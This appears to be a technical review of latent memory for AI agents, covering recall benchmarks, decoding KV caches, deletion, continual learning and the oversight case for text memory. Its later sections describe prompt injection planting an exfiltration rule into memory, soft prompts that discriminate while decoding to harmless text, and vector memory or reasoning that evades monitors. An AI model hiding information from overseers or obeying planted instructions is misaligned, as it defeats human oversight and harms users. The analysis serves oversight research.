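The trained memories did no better than a sliding window with no long-term memory. The 8,000-token window is 25% of a 32,000-token text and about 6% of a 128,000-token text, and most of the pass-key scores are close to those shares. The models apparently returned a needle when it was inside the window and almost never otherwise. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, which Tandon and colleagues also combined with sliding windows, followed the same pattern.

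By the end of the example session, the access key is about 18,000 tokens outside the window, so TTT-E2E would almost certainly lose it. Full attention isn't fully reliable either, since it returned only 64% of UUIDs even at 8,000 tokens. This suggests that these 3-billion-weight models copy long strings poorly at any distance.

Tandon and colleagues attribute the result to the purpose of their method, which is to predict text better without recalling every detail. The method compresses the text by leaving out details that seem irrelevant. A needle has nothing to do with the passage around it, so it looks like a detail to drop.

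The update rule may add to the problem. TTT-E2E takes each gradient step on the average loss over about 1,000 tokens. If the access key takes up 20 of them, it contributes 2% of the terms in that average. Random characters produce large losses, so the key's share of the gradient may be bigger than 2%. But the model trains on the key only once, and one step is unlikely to make all 32 characters the most probable output.

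### Titan-Llama: adding the memory to an existing model

In *Titan-Llama*, Pan and Behrouz (2026) added Titans memories to an existing model, Llama-3.2-1B. They converted only the first four layers and left full attention in the rest. Behrouz is also the first author of the Titans paper.

A converted layer divides the text into segments of 512 tokens and attends only within the current one. The method relies on the fact that the output $O$ of full attention splits exactly into a part from earlier segments and a part from the current segment:

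$$O = \lambda\, O_{\text{hist}} + (1-\lambda)\, O_{\text{local}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_{\text{hist}}}{Z_{\text{hist}} + Z_{\text{local}}}$$

$Z_{\text{hist}}$ and $Z_{\text{local}}$ are the sums of the unnormalized attention weights in the two parts. Titan-Llama computes $O_{\text{local}}$ with ordinary attention. A small network that trains on the keys and values of each finished segment estimates $O_{\text{hist}}$, and a learned gate estimates $\lambda$.

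Pan and Behrouz froze the original weights and trained 17 million added ones. They first tried to make the memory reproduce the original model's $O_{\text{hist}}$, but this didn't work well. They then trained the added weights on next-token prediction, with sequences of up to 16,000 tokens, and afterwards on long-text tasks.

| % correct on RULER | Full attention, 4K | Titan-Llama, 4K | Full attention, 32K | Titan-Llama, 32K |
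|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 78.7 |
| Multi-key | 82.0 | 91.3 | 57.3 | 39.3 |
| Multi-query | 99.5 | 96.5 | 83.5 | 34.5 |
| Multi-value | 99.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 |

At 4,000 tokens, Titan-Llama came close to full attention on most tasks and beat it on the multi-key task. That lead may come from its extra training, which the full-attention model didn't have. At 32,000 tokens, twice the training length, Titan-Llama fell behind on all four tasks, by 49 points on the multi-query task and by 17 to 21 points on the other three. It did better than full attention at finding a text's most common words, which doesn't depend on recalling any single detail.

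Titan-Llama's 78.7% on single needles is an average of very different scores. At 32,000 tokens, it returned 100% of pass keys, 88% of numbers and 48% of UUIDs. Full attention averaged 99.3% over the same three types, so it must have returned at least about 98% of UUIDs.

Pan and Behrouz also claim that Titan-Llama beats full attention on UUIDs, scoring 92% at 8,000 tokens and 86% at 16,000, against 64% for full attention at both lengths. But their baseline scores match those that Tandon and colleagues published for their own 3-billion-weight models, with one exception. Pan and Behrouz give full attention's UUID score at 32,000 tokens as 83%, which is Tandon and colleagues' figure for 64,000. The 64% therefore appears to come from a different model with different training. Llama-3.2-1B with full attention averaged 100% over the three needle types at 16,000 tokens, so it must have returned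 every UUID.

It is hard to tell what the memory contributes because the later layers kept full attention. When Pan and Behrouz left the memory out, single-needle recall was 0% at 8,000 tokens and above, even though those layers could still attend to the needle. The later layers, which were frozen, evidently depend on information that the first four layers normally gather. The memory may store the needle itself, or it may only restore enough of the early layers' usual output for the later layers to find the needle.

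Pan and Behrouz also restricted the later layers to local windows, so that earlier segments could affect the answer only through the memory. Recall stayed low on most RULER tasks, but the memory still helped with multiple-choice questions about long texts. On LongHealth, it raised accuracy from 15.8% to 32.3%, compared with 54.3% for full attention. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories and articles, it raised accuracy from 26.8% to 35.2%, compared with 43.3% for full attention. This suggests that the memory carries the general content of earlier segments, and that Titan-Llama's exact recall comes mainly from its remaining attention layers.

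### Two small tests by outside researchers

Google had not released code for Titans, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own version for *Titans Revisited*. They had to guess at parts of the design, such as whether the model makes predictions from every chunk of text or only the last. They used inputs of 128 to 512 tokens, with chunks typically 32 to 128 tokens long, and ran no needle tests.

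The model filled in masked words in news articles with 5.51% accuracy with the memory and 5.23% without it, compared with 5.58% for an ordinary transformer that saw the whole input at once. The memory helped more in predicting which film a person would watch next, where it raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, close to the 0.45 of an established recommender. These results show that the memory can carry useful information between short chunks, but not how well it recalls details from long texts.

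Di Nepi and colleagues also tested whether the memory could learn on its own by freezing the rest of a trained model and continuing to update the memory on further articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more passes it slowly fell. They suggest that the frozen layers kept producing the same kinds of keys and values while the memory drifted away from what those layers could use.

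This test differs from normal use, in which the memory updates once on each new text. Titan-Llama also has a frozen base model, but its memory helps, probably because Pan and Behrouz trained the parts that connect it to that model. The result is still a reason for caution about agents that would keep updating the memory for weeks, since more updates may not add usable knowledge.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested recall directly by giving 10, 25 or 50 facts to a Titans memory-as-a-context model with vectors of only 128 numbers. The training loss showed that the model had stored every fact, but it completed only 0 to 40% of them correctly in free-form answers, compared with 45 to 85% when it could choose from a list. They attribute the failure to interference between facts stored in the same weights.

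The test illustrates the difference between fitting a fact and being able to retrieve it with a question, but it is weak evidence about Titans. Such a small model may write poorly. Zahn and Chana describe the set-up in little detail and don't state how many options the lists contained, so even 45% could be close to guessing. They also propose a rival system, Knowledge Objects, which scored 100%. It stores each fact as a text record that a program looks up by subject and property.

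Their tests of text memory are more thorough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 99 to 100% of questions correctly with up to 7,000 facts in its prompt. After compressing 2,000 facts into a summary about 37 times shorter, it answered 40% correctly and said it lacked the information for the other 60%. Text also loses details under heavy compression, but the model gave no wrong answers in this test.

### How both sets of results can be right

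Text length doesn't fully explain the disagreement. At 16,000 tokens, the memory-as-a-context version of Titans retrieved 98.4% of pass keys, while TTT-KVB, which has several times as many weights, retrieved 43%.

The difference more likely comes from how much training each memory got in retrieving details. Tandon and colleagues did most of their training on texts of 8,000 tokens, the same length as the attention window. The model could attend to the whole text, so it had no reason to learn to retrieve details from its memory. Only the later fine-tuning, with 5% as many tokens, used longer texts, and these were books, where a random string from 50,000 tokens back almost never helps to predict the next word. The Titans model without attention, by contrast, had to rely on its memory for all earlier context from the first training step. UniGist reports much the same problem in compressors that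 train with access to recent text.

Training on the test task can also produce strong recall in a fixed-size memory. *Kathleen Remembers* (Fountzoulas, 2026) reports a small example, a model of about 200,000 weights that reads text byte by byte. During use, the model adds key-value pairs to a single memory vector without taking gradient steps. After training on needle tests of up to 512 bytes, it correctly returned 81% of the needle's bytes in texts of 2,048 bytes.

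In an earlier version of this model, the memory's output alone was 90% correct at 2,048 bytes, but the full model scored 0.5%. The rest of the network had never trained at that length, and it produced unusually strong outputs that outweighed the memory's. A low needle score therefore doesn't prove that a memory has lost the string. TTT-E2E's failures could have a similar cause, although its memory can't be read separately in the same way.

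Recall results also depend on the type of needle. Tested only on pass keys, Titan-Llama would appear to match full attention at 32,000 tokens, but it fails about half the time on UUIDs. Ordinary language-modeling scores are an even poorer guide to recall. TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than full attention at 128,000 tokens. A version of Titan-Llama with 1,024-token segments did so at every length from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, but on the multi-query test at 32,000 tokens it scored 42.2%, against 83.5% for full attention.

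For an agent, the remaining attention layers may matter most. In Tandon and colleagues' tests, using full attention in every sixth layer raised pass-key recall at 32,000 tokens from 26% to 88%, without any trained memory. But the KV caches of these layers still grow with the text. Titan-Llama uses 24% less memory than full attention during generation, but loses much of the benefit of a fixed-size state.

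## Reading, correcting and deleting a memory that is not text

A memory can still contain an access key when the model fails to return it, as Fountzoulas's small model showed with its needles. A developer who wants the key gone then has no easy way to check. In a text file, the developer can find the key, delete it and look again. People call such a memory human-readable, but the term runs together five abilities:

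- reading what the memory contains
- correcting one item without disturbing the rest
- deleting one item so that it no longer affects the agent
- tracing an item to the session or document it came from
- limiting which people and agents can use the memory

A memory can allow reading, correcting or deleting without allowing the other two. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 about the near future of AI, describes agents with a long-term memory that people can't easily read. Their operators can still erase or suspend any agent's memory at will. They give an agent the same problem twice, wiping its memory in between, and compare the answers.

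The table shows what each form allows if the system has kept only the memory itself and deleted the text behind it.

| Form | Read | Correct one item | Delete one item | Trace to source | Limit access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes | Directly | Edit the line | Delete the line and its copies | If the note names its source | By file |
| Cache of one session | With the model's weights | Append a correction | Whole session only | To a position in the session | By file |
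| Compressed tokens of one document | Partly, with a decoder | Decode, edit, compress again | Whole document only | To the document | By file |
| Mixed pool | By questioning the model | Overwrite, in some designs | Rarely (Larimar is an exception) | Only if vectors have labels | One pool per user |
| User embedding | Hardly | No general method | No general method | No | One vector per user |
| Weights | By questioning the model | Train further | Not reliably | No | One adapter per user |

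### The oversight argument

The safety case for text memory rests on four premises:

1. People who supervise an agent need to see what it carries from one session to the next.
2. Text memory lets them see it.
3. Latent memory doesn't.
4. No tool reliably turns latent memory back into text.

If all four are true, replacing text with vectors takes away something that supervisors need.

*AI 2027* comes closest to making this argument about memory itself. In its March 2027 section, a fictional company builds an agent whose long-term memory is "a bundle of vectors instead of text". Some memories last for one task, while others are shared by all the agents of a person, a company or a job type. Researchers who used to read the model's reasoning now have to ask it for a summary or rely on limited tools. In the scenario, the reason for the change is that vectors can hold more information. A token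 from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries 16.6 bits, and the vectors inside a model could carry over 1,000 times more. The scenario is a forecast, and to its authors' knowledge, no leading company had yet built such a system into a frontier model.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working toward an answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue for readable reasoning because an automated monitor can search this text for signs of intended misbehavior. They warn that models that reason in vectors might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the same warning. Both works are about reasoning within a task, so applying their argument to memory between sessions is an inference.

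Korbak and colleagues point out that in a transformer, information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token, so long chains of reasoning have to pass through text at some point. The Recurrent Memory Transformer adds another route, because the last layer's output for one segment becomes part of the first layer's input for the next. A saved KV cache doesn't add one, because each layer uses only its own stored keys and values.

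A harmless memory note is also weaker evidence of harmless intent than a harmless chain of thought. According to Korbak and colleagues, training for correct answers doesn't directly reward or punish what a model writes in its reasoning, so the reasoning may contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. A memory note is more like an answer, in that the model may have learned to make it look good.

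How closely supervisors need to inspect an agent's memory also depends on the agent. They can watch its actions and test its behavior, and Korbak and colleagues themselves treat monitoring as one imperfect layer of safety among several. Inspection matters most when an agent writes its own memory and acts on it without approval, and much less when the memory is a cached product manual.

### What text notes show and what they leave out

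Notes can be badly incomplete. Kfir and Kfir cite an experiment with 50 conversations, each containing four planted facts. A repeatedly updated summary preserved 14.0% of the facts exactly, while a search over stored text returned 89.5%. In one example from that work, an instruction to use type hints everywhere lost the word "everywhere". Kfir and Kfir also cite a test in which three rounds of compression lost 54% of a project's constraints.

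These losses damage the record of what happened, but they don't hide what the agent carries into the next session. If text is its only memory, that session can't know about the missing "everywhere" either. To pass on anything that a reader of the text would miss, the agent would have to leave it elsewhere, such as in the project's files, or use words in a way that people don't recognize. Korbak and colleagues consider such private meanings possible but say that models tend to use language as people do, because they learned it from human text.

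Length is a more practical problem. A daily transcript of 30,000 tokens has about 22,500 words, which would take a person an hour and a half to read at 250 words a minute. A person can read short notes, but a large archive needs an automated reader. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* uses a prompted language model to rate the legibility and coverage of reasoning. A similar prompt could rate notes, though a clear and detailed note can still be false.

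### Turning vectors back into text

A full KV cache is nearly as readable as its transcript for anyone who has the model's weights. The simplest method is to load the cache and ask the model to repeat the conversation. A lookup is more dependable. In the first layer, attention has not yet mixed in anything from other tokens, so the value vector of token $x_i$ depends on that token alone:

$$v_i = W_V\,\operatorname{norm}(e_{x_i})$$

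Here $e_{x_i}$ is the token's embedding and $W_V$ is the layer's value matrix. For Llama-3.1-8B, a program can compute this vector for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary and match each stored value to the closest one. Rounding the cache would probably not prevent this, because each value has 1,024 numbers to compare. Anyone who copies the cache file can therefore recover the conversation. Kfir and Kfir treat stored caches as sensitive as a precaution, but they do not claim that anyone can turn them back into text.

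The lookup doesn't work on trained caches such as Cartridges, because gradient descent has moved their vectors away from those of any token. Compressed memories need a trained decoder to turn them back into text. Zhang and colleagues tested how well NextMem could restore a passage from its 15 vectors. Its F1 score for word overlap ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 across five datasets, compared with 0.61 to 0.79 for a released version of the in-context autoencoder and 0.03 to 0.13 for DyPRAG, which converts a passage into a LoRA adapter. DyPRAG is meant to supply knowledge for answers rather than restore text, but its result suggests that memory in weights is especially hard to read back.

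High average scores can hide serious errors. Zhang and colleagues used NextMem to encode and decode descriptions of a fictional woman named Alice. It restored a 91-word description almost perfectly. At 190 words, near the maximum length it was trained on, the decoded text changed her home from Los Angeles to San Francisco, her electric violin to a bass and her cat to a rabbit. NextMem decoded the end of a 263-word description, which said she was severely allergic to peanuts, as "She has no dietary restrictions."

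Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the main events of her life survived. But the false sentence is as fluent as the true ones, so someone reading only the decoded text can't tell which to trust. Correcting the memory by decoding it, editing the text and encoding it again could also introduce errors in sentences that nobody meant to change.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a more direct way to edit. They changed names and other details in an eight-sentence paragraph, one sentence at a time, and measured which vectors changed. Edits early in the paragraph mostly affected early vectors, and later edits affected later ones. It might therefore be possible to edit a memory by replacing only a few vectors, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Since NextMem computes each vector from the ones before it, a replaced vector might not fit with those that follow.

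### Models trained to describe activations

One way to check a decoded text is to turn it back into a vector and compare the result with the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train models with this comparison. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation $h$ in words. Another, the reconstructor, has to recover the activation from the description alone:

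$$d = \text{Verbalizer}(h), \qquad \hat h = \text{Reconstructor}(d), \qquad \text{reward} = -\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$$

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions become more informative as the reconstructions improve. The company discusses using the method in pre-release safety tests to learn what Claude has not put into words.

The descriptions can contain information that a model doesn't give when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B and English essays by writers who each had one of nine native languages. The researchers used 32 wordings to ask the model for attributes such as the writer's native language, and gave it either the text or descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. With almost every wording, the model was more accurate when it had the descriptions.

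Other researchers train a model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) report in *Activation Oracles* that such models match or beat the best earlier methods on auditing tests, where the task is to uncover something hidden in a model.

These tools weaken the premise that nobody can read latent memory, but they are not yet reliable enough to refute it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites results in which an explanation came from the verbalizer's own processing rather than from the model being observed. The verbalizer is a language model, so it can fill a gap with something plausible, much as NextMem's decoder did with Alice's diet. A good reconstruction score doesn't rule this out, because a description can help identify an activation even if some of its details are false.

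The tools also describe activations in general terms. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that a description consists of four or five short fragments. These might show that an agent's memory concerns a test server, but probably wouldn't be enough to recover a 32-character key. Each description covers one layer at one token position. Describing every position in a 30,000-token session would produce more text than the transcript, so an auditor would have to choose which positions to examine.

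Memory in weights has no stored activation to describe, but an auditor could run the model with and without an adapter and compare the activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that a describer trained for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model. A describer might therefore work on a model with a session adapter without new training. In another test, they added and subtracted activations to form analogies. The descriptions mostly named the resulting word but rarely the subtracted one, so such descriptions may be a poor way to confirm what an operator has removed.

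### A working prompt next to unrelated text

Even a correct translation of a vector into words may not explain what the vector does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested the most obvious way to read a soft prompt, which is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding is closest. They trained prompts to do one task well while staying close to a text $t$ about something else:

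$$\min_p\ \ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - E(t)\rVert^2}{L}$$

The task loss $\ell$ is low when the prompt $p$ makes the frozen model classify correctly, $E(t)$ is the sequence of embeddings of the unrelated text, and $L$ is its length. The weight $\gamma$ was 0.01 in the main experiment. Khashabi and colleagues used 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. These are the averages for GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million weights:

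| Task | Accuracy of an unrestricted prompt, % | Accuracy next to unrelated text, % | Word overlap with that text (F1), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer wanted | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy but read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews but read as a line of computer code. Prompts close to a correct description of the task did no better than prompts close to unrelated text. The effect was stronger in larger models. In sorting film reviews into two classes, the relative loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% with the largest.

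Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons for this. Each word has a region of vectors closest to it, and all of them decode to that word. A soft prompt also enters before the first layer, so every layer can amplify a small difference within that region into a large difference in behavior.

The experiment is limited as evidence about agent memory because the researchers deliberately searched for misleading prompts and tested only the nearest-word method on models that are now old and small. A trained decoder should be much better at reading vectors made by its own encoder, but the same problem could arise. Zhang and colleagues found that NextMem still restored text well after they added moderate random noise to its vectors, so many different vectors decode to nearly the same words. Accurate decoding doesn't show whether those vectors all have the same effect on the agent.

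### Deleting one source

Deletion is complete if the memory is the same as it would have been without the deleted item. When each document is stored separately, as a cache or in compressed form, a program can meet this standard by deleting a file, provided no other memory was trained on or computed from that document. In a mixed memory, each new session changes what is already stored.

To remove one session completely, a program has to restore a copy of the memory from before that session and reprocess every later session. For MemoryLLM, deleting a session 100 sessions later means repeating 5,900 writes, at 59 per session, which is possible only if someone has kept the old state and the later texts. Waiting for the pool to overwrite the session's vectors doesn't fully remove the session, because the model had those vectors as input when it wrote the next ones.

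Shortcuts for removing a memory leave traces or work only in narrow cases. After Zhou and colleagues hid outdated records in a cache, the model could still answer most questions about the earlier state. Larimar can remove a statement only if the program has its exact wording and the memory is not too full.

Proving that a deletion worked is also hard, because a model may fail to return the key even when the memory still holds it. A stricter test rebuilds the memory without the deleted source, then compares answers from the edited and rebuilt memories on many questions that might bring the information back.

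Plain text can also be hard to delete completely, because a deleted line may survive in a transcript, a summary, a search index or a backup. According to Kfir and Kfir, the memory system Zep marks outdated facts as invalid instead of deleting them. That is suitable for recording the change from SQLite to PostgreSQL, but not for removing an access key. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have personal data erased. Kfir and Kfir say that deleting a session from their proposed system would help with this but wouldn't guarantee compliance, because the operator would also have to erase or invalidate every copy derived from it. Removing one passage from a session may require rebuilding the session's cache. They mention KVEraser, a learned method for erasing parts of a cache, but claim no guarantee of deletion.

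### Poisoned memories

An attacker can try to plant a false memory. Suppose the coding agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send error logs to an outside address, and saves the instruction as a project rule that affects every later session. In a text memory, a person or a program can find the address, see when the agent saved it and delete the entry. Kfir and Kfir propose treating all instructions from past sessions as untrusted historical data, which is easier when the agent can recognize an instruction.

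If a compressor reads the same page, the rule may enter the vectors without appearing as a sentence. Compression might also lose the rule, since gist tokens recalled unexpected remarks less well at higher compression ratios, but an attacker can make that less likely by repeating the sentence or making it fit the topic. Once the operator discovers the page, they need to trace what it changed in memory. If each document has its own set of vectors, the operator can delete the page's set. With a mixed pool or an adapter, the only complete remedy is to restore a state from before the attack.

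Somebody who can write vectors directly into the store has more options. Khashabi and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a company that ranks job applications with a soft prompt. The prompt discriminates against a minority group, but the words nearest to its vectors form a harmless description of the task. Customers who check the description, and even some who test a few applications, could miss the problem. Their experiment shows that prompts with such misleading readings exist.

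Readable reasoning offers a second chance to catch an attack. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a model that wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A model with a poisoned latent memory might also state what it is about to do, but it may be less able to name the source, because the memory has no quotation or date attached.

### Memories that several users share

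Access control matters most when several people use one agent, such as a home assistant. When MemArt searches its stored cache blocks, the closest match may belong to someone else. Qian and colleagues therefore attach a face or palmprint template to each block. The system compares the current user's face or palm with these templates and searches only the blocks whose templates match closely enough.

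In tests on seven sets of face images, the system accepted the owner in 95.71% of cases on average and another enrolled user in 0.86%. On the hardest set of faces, it refused owners in 14% of cases. With ten sets of palmprints, the average acceptance rates were 97.60% for owners and 2.00% for other users, and the highest rate for other users was 6%. The model's answers had an average F1 score of 20 to 24 out of 100 for users with access, compared with 5 to 7 for other users.

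The tests were small, with no more than five users in any pool. Every acceptance rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 trials per set. Errors would also add up in a larger pool. If each comparison wrongly succeeds 2% of the time, a person using a pool with 1,000 others would open the memories of about 20 of them. Qian and colleagues don't report how often MemArt leaks memories without the gate, so the size of the original problem is unclear.

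The same template could protect a text record, because this gate does not depend on vectors. Storing each user's memories separately would be safer than keeping them in one searchable pool, whether they are text or vectors. Shared caches have their own weakness, because a prompt that matches a stored prefix gets a faster answer. Someone who guesses the beginning of another user's prompt could confirm the guess by timing the response, even if the system never returns any of that user's text.

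### Text as the record, vectors as a copy

Many of these problems become easier if the system keeps the source text and treats the vectors as a rebuildable copy, as KV-LTM and LatentMem do. People can then read and correct the text, delete a record together with everything computed from it, and trace each set of vectors to its source. This requires strict bookkeeping. If a developer changes SQLite to PostgreSQL in the notes but the program rebuilds the vectors only at night, the agent may keep working from SQLite until then. KV-LTM's design stores separate checksums for the text and the cache, and rebuilds a damaged cache only from text that has passed its check.

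Keeping the source text alongside an exact KV cache restores nearly all the advantages of plain-text memory. The cache affects the model just as the text would, so an auditor can learn as much from reading the text as from reading an ordinary prompt. The auditor can also detect planted vectors by recomputing the cache from the text and checking that it matches the stored one within rounding error.

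Compressed and trained vectors leave more uncertainty. The source text shows what went into them, but not what the compressor dropped or what training added. Laguna and colleagues found that Cartridges harm answers to unrelated questions, which reading the cached documents would not have revealed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues in formal terms that a monitor that reads activations can do better than one that reads the transcript only where the activations contain something the transcript doesn't, such as a secret that fine-tuning has put into the model.

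An operator can look for such effects by running the same prompts once with the source text and once with the vectors, then comparing the model's behavior. The prompts should include tasks unrelated to the memory. However, like the customers in Khashabi and colleagues' example, the operator learns only about the cases tested.

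## Whether learning in the weights will make memory files obsolete

If an agent's weights kept learning from its work, the agent might need no notes. It would know without loading a file that a project uses PostgreSQL, just as it already knows Python. Test-time training doesn't provide this yet, because in the published experiments its updates last for only one input.

Memory files would become obsolete only if models could store new knowledge in their weights without losing old knowledge, and agents could recall that new knowledge exactly enough to act on it. Providers would also have to be able to afford separate weights for each user or team, and nobody could need a written record for anything else.

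### The dispute over continual learning

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called language models' lack of continual learning, the ability to build on past knowledge gradually, a "huge huge problem" that researchers wouldn't solve within a few years. According to Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever agreed with him some months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas then predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

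Others doubt that the weights need to change. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger versions of current systems to become indistinguishable from human learners. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a weaker claim, that models could transform the world even without continual learning, which could be true even if Patel is right about what they lack.

Patel developed his case in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, which appeared by June 2026. He begins with the opposing view that if a new employee needs six months to become productive, a long enough context window could hold those six months. At 30,000 tokens per working day, six months is about 3.9 million tokens, and several companies already offer windows of 1 to 2 million.

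Patel replies that a KV cache can't keep growing as a model learns from more users, and that compressing experience into weights helps a model generalize. He also considers it wasteful that models learn nothing from serving users. By his estimate, this work takes 30 to 50% of a lab's computing power, and he says it exposes the model's real mistakes and the unwritten habits of organizations.

Most of this argument concerns one shared model that learns from everyone's use. Such a model might get better at moving projects between databases, but it wouldn't contain a particular developer's choice of database, which shouldn't be available to other customers' agents anyway. Patel could therefore be right about learning from deployment even if agents still need memory files.

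### Three ways to add knowledge

Training on new examples changes weights that older knowledge depends on. Researchers call the resulting loss of knowledge catastrophic forgetting. The Titans example with a four-number memory showed the same interference on a small scale.

Sparse memory fine-tuning is meant to limit the damage by changing very few weights. It needs a model with memory layers, which are large tables of trained keys and values. Each token uses only a few rows of a table. For new text, the program updates only the rows that this text uses much more than ordinary text does. A new fact can still damage an old one that shares its rows.

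Doc-to-LoRA trains a separate network in advance to read a document and output a LoRA adapter in a single pass, with no gradient steps for the new document. The original weights don't change, so removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. An agent would still have to choose or combine adapters from hundreds of sessions. It is also doubtful that the adapters preserve exact details, since Zhang and colleagues could recover almost nothing from the adapters of DyPRAG, another system of this type.

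SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and others introduced in 2025, lets a model write its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from it. SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model on this text, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage. If the copy improves, SEAL rewards the self-edit, so the model learns to write useful ones.

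Behrouz, Hashemi and others at Google Research and Cornell later used SEAL as the starting point for one half of their sleep method. They report these percentages of correct answers to SQuAD questions, with no passage in the prompt:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages in one training run |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without self-written data | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
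| Sleep without its self-written data | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model almost nothing it could use in an answer. Most of the improvement came from training on text the model had written itself, much as Cartridges improved through self-study. The sleep method's lead over SEAL is small, and its three-point lead on the larger test, which has 974 questions, could be partly chance.

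### Hope: blocks that learn at different speeds

Google's approach to forgetting began with Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, a post of 7 November 2025. They describe a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another, and aim to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. Their test model, Hope, builds on Titans and adds a chain of feed-forward networks, or blocks:

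$$y_t = \text{MLP}_k(\cdots \text{MLP}_2(\text{MLP}_1(x_t)))$$

Block $\ell$ collects gradients for $C_\ell$ tokens and then updates its weights. If the first block updates every 1,000 tokens and the second every 10,000, the 30,000-token example session updates the first block 30 times and the second three times. The fast block picks up recent details, while the slow one changes too rarely for one odd remark to overwrite much. An ordinary transformer has only the two extremes: attention that responds to every token and feed-forward weights that never change after training.

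Gabe Goodhart of IBM commented that Google's results don't resolve forgetting, though they suggest that spreading updates over several time scales reduces interference. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), who developed Hope, have since acknowledged in *Language Models Need Sleep* that it only postpones forgetting, because new knowledge still has to fit into the same number of weights. Hope can also forget when several blocks update at the same time.

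### The sleep method

The remedy is to stop taking input from time to time and move knowledge from a fast block to a slower one. Behrouz and colleagues call this consolidation, after the process that stabilizes memories in a sleeping brain. It takes place just before the fast block's next update:

1. The program computes the fast block's update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a new "expert", a pair of thin matrices like a LoRA adapter, to the slower block.
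3. The model in its old state acts as the teacher and writes text. The student is the same model with the pending update and the new expert. The program trains only the new expert, until the student behaves like the teacher.
4. The program applies the pending update and clears any temporary experts in the fast block, so that it can reuse their space.

The older weights of the slow block stay frozen, so the new knowledge can't overwrite them. But every expert takes up room. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building the extra weights in from the start and switching them on when needed. That supply would run out after enough sleeps unless the model also clears old experts.

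Training the new matrices $A$ and $B$ combines a reward $r$ with a penalty for predictions that differ from the teacher's:

$$\max_{A,B}\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(P_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, P_{\text{student}})\big], \qquad r = \gamma\, r_{\text{meaning}} + (1-\gamma)\, r_{\text{wording}}$$

The student gets the beginning of a text the teacher wrote and earns the reward by continuing it. Another model judges whether the continuation matches the teacher's in meaning. The wording score is one minus the share of tokens that would need changing, and drops to zero if the texts differ too much. If a 32-character access key took one token per character, a copy with one wrong character would still get a wording score of 0.97. The reward therefore barely drops for an error that makes the key useless, although the penalty term also pushes the student toward the right characters.

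In the second stage, dreaming, the model rehearses given material by writing several synthetic texts, or "dreams", based on it. For each dream, the program also activates a randomly chosen expert, which is meant to link knowledge from different areas. The program keeps the dreams with the highest gradient-based importance scores, plus a few random ones. As in SEAL, it then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each dream and rewards the dreams whose copies improve.

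Dreaming needs a way to measure improvement. SQuAD comes with questions and answers, but a private coding session doesn't. The agent would have to write its own test, and it would probably leave out whatever it hadn't recognized as important.

### How far the results go

In the most direct test of forgetting, models learned to translate Kalamang and Manchu, two languages missing from their original training. A model with no sleep phase lost most of what it had gained when it learned the two languages one after the other. Hope with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. Cartridges and ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the model without sleep on at least one of the languages. Behrouz and colleagues also report that their method was the most accurate of those compared on three tests that keep adding new categories of text.

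However, a sequence of two languages is short compared with the hundreds of updates an agent would go through in a year if it updated its weights every night. The SQuAD test used 200 passages, but the model trained on all of them in one run, so it doesn't test a long sequence of updates either.

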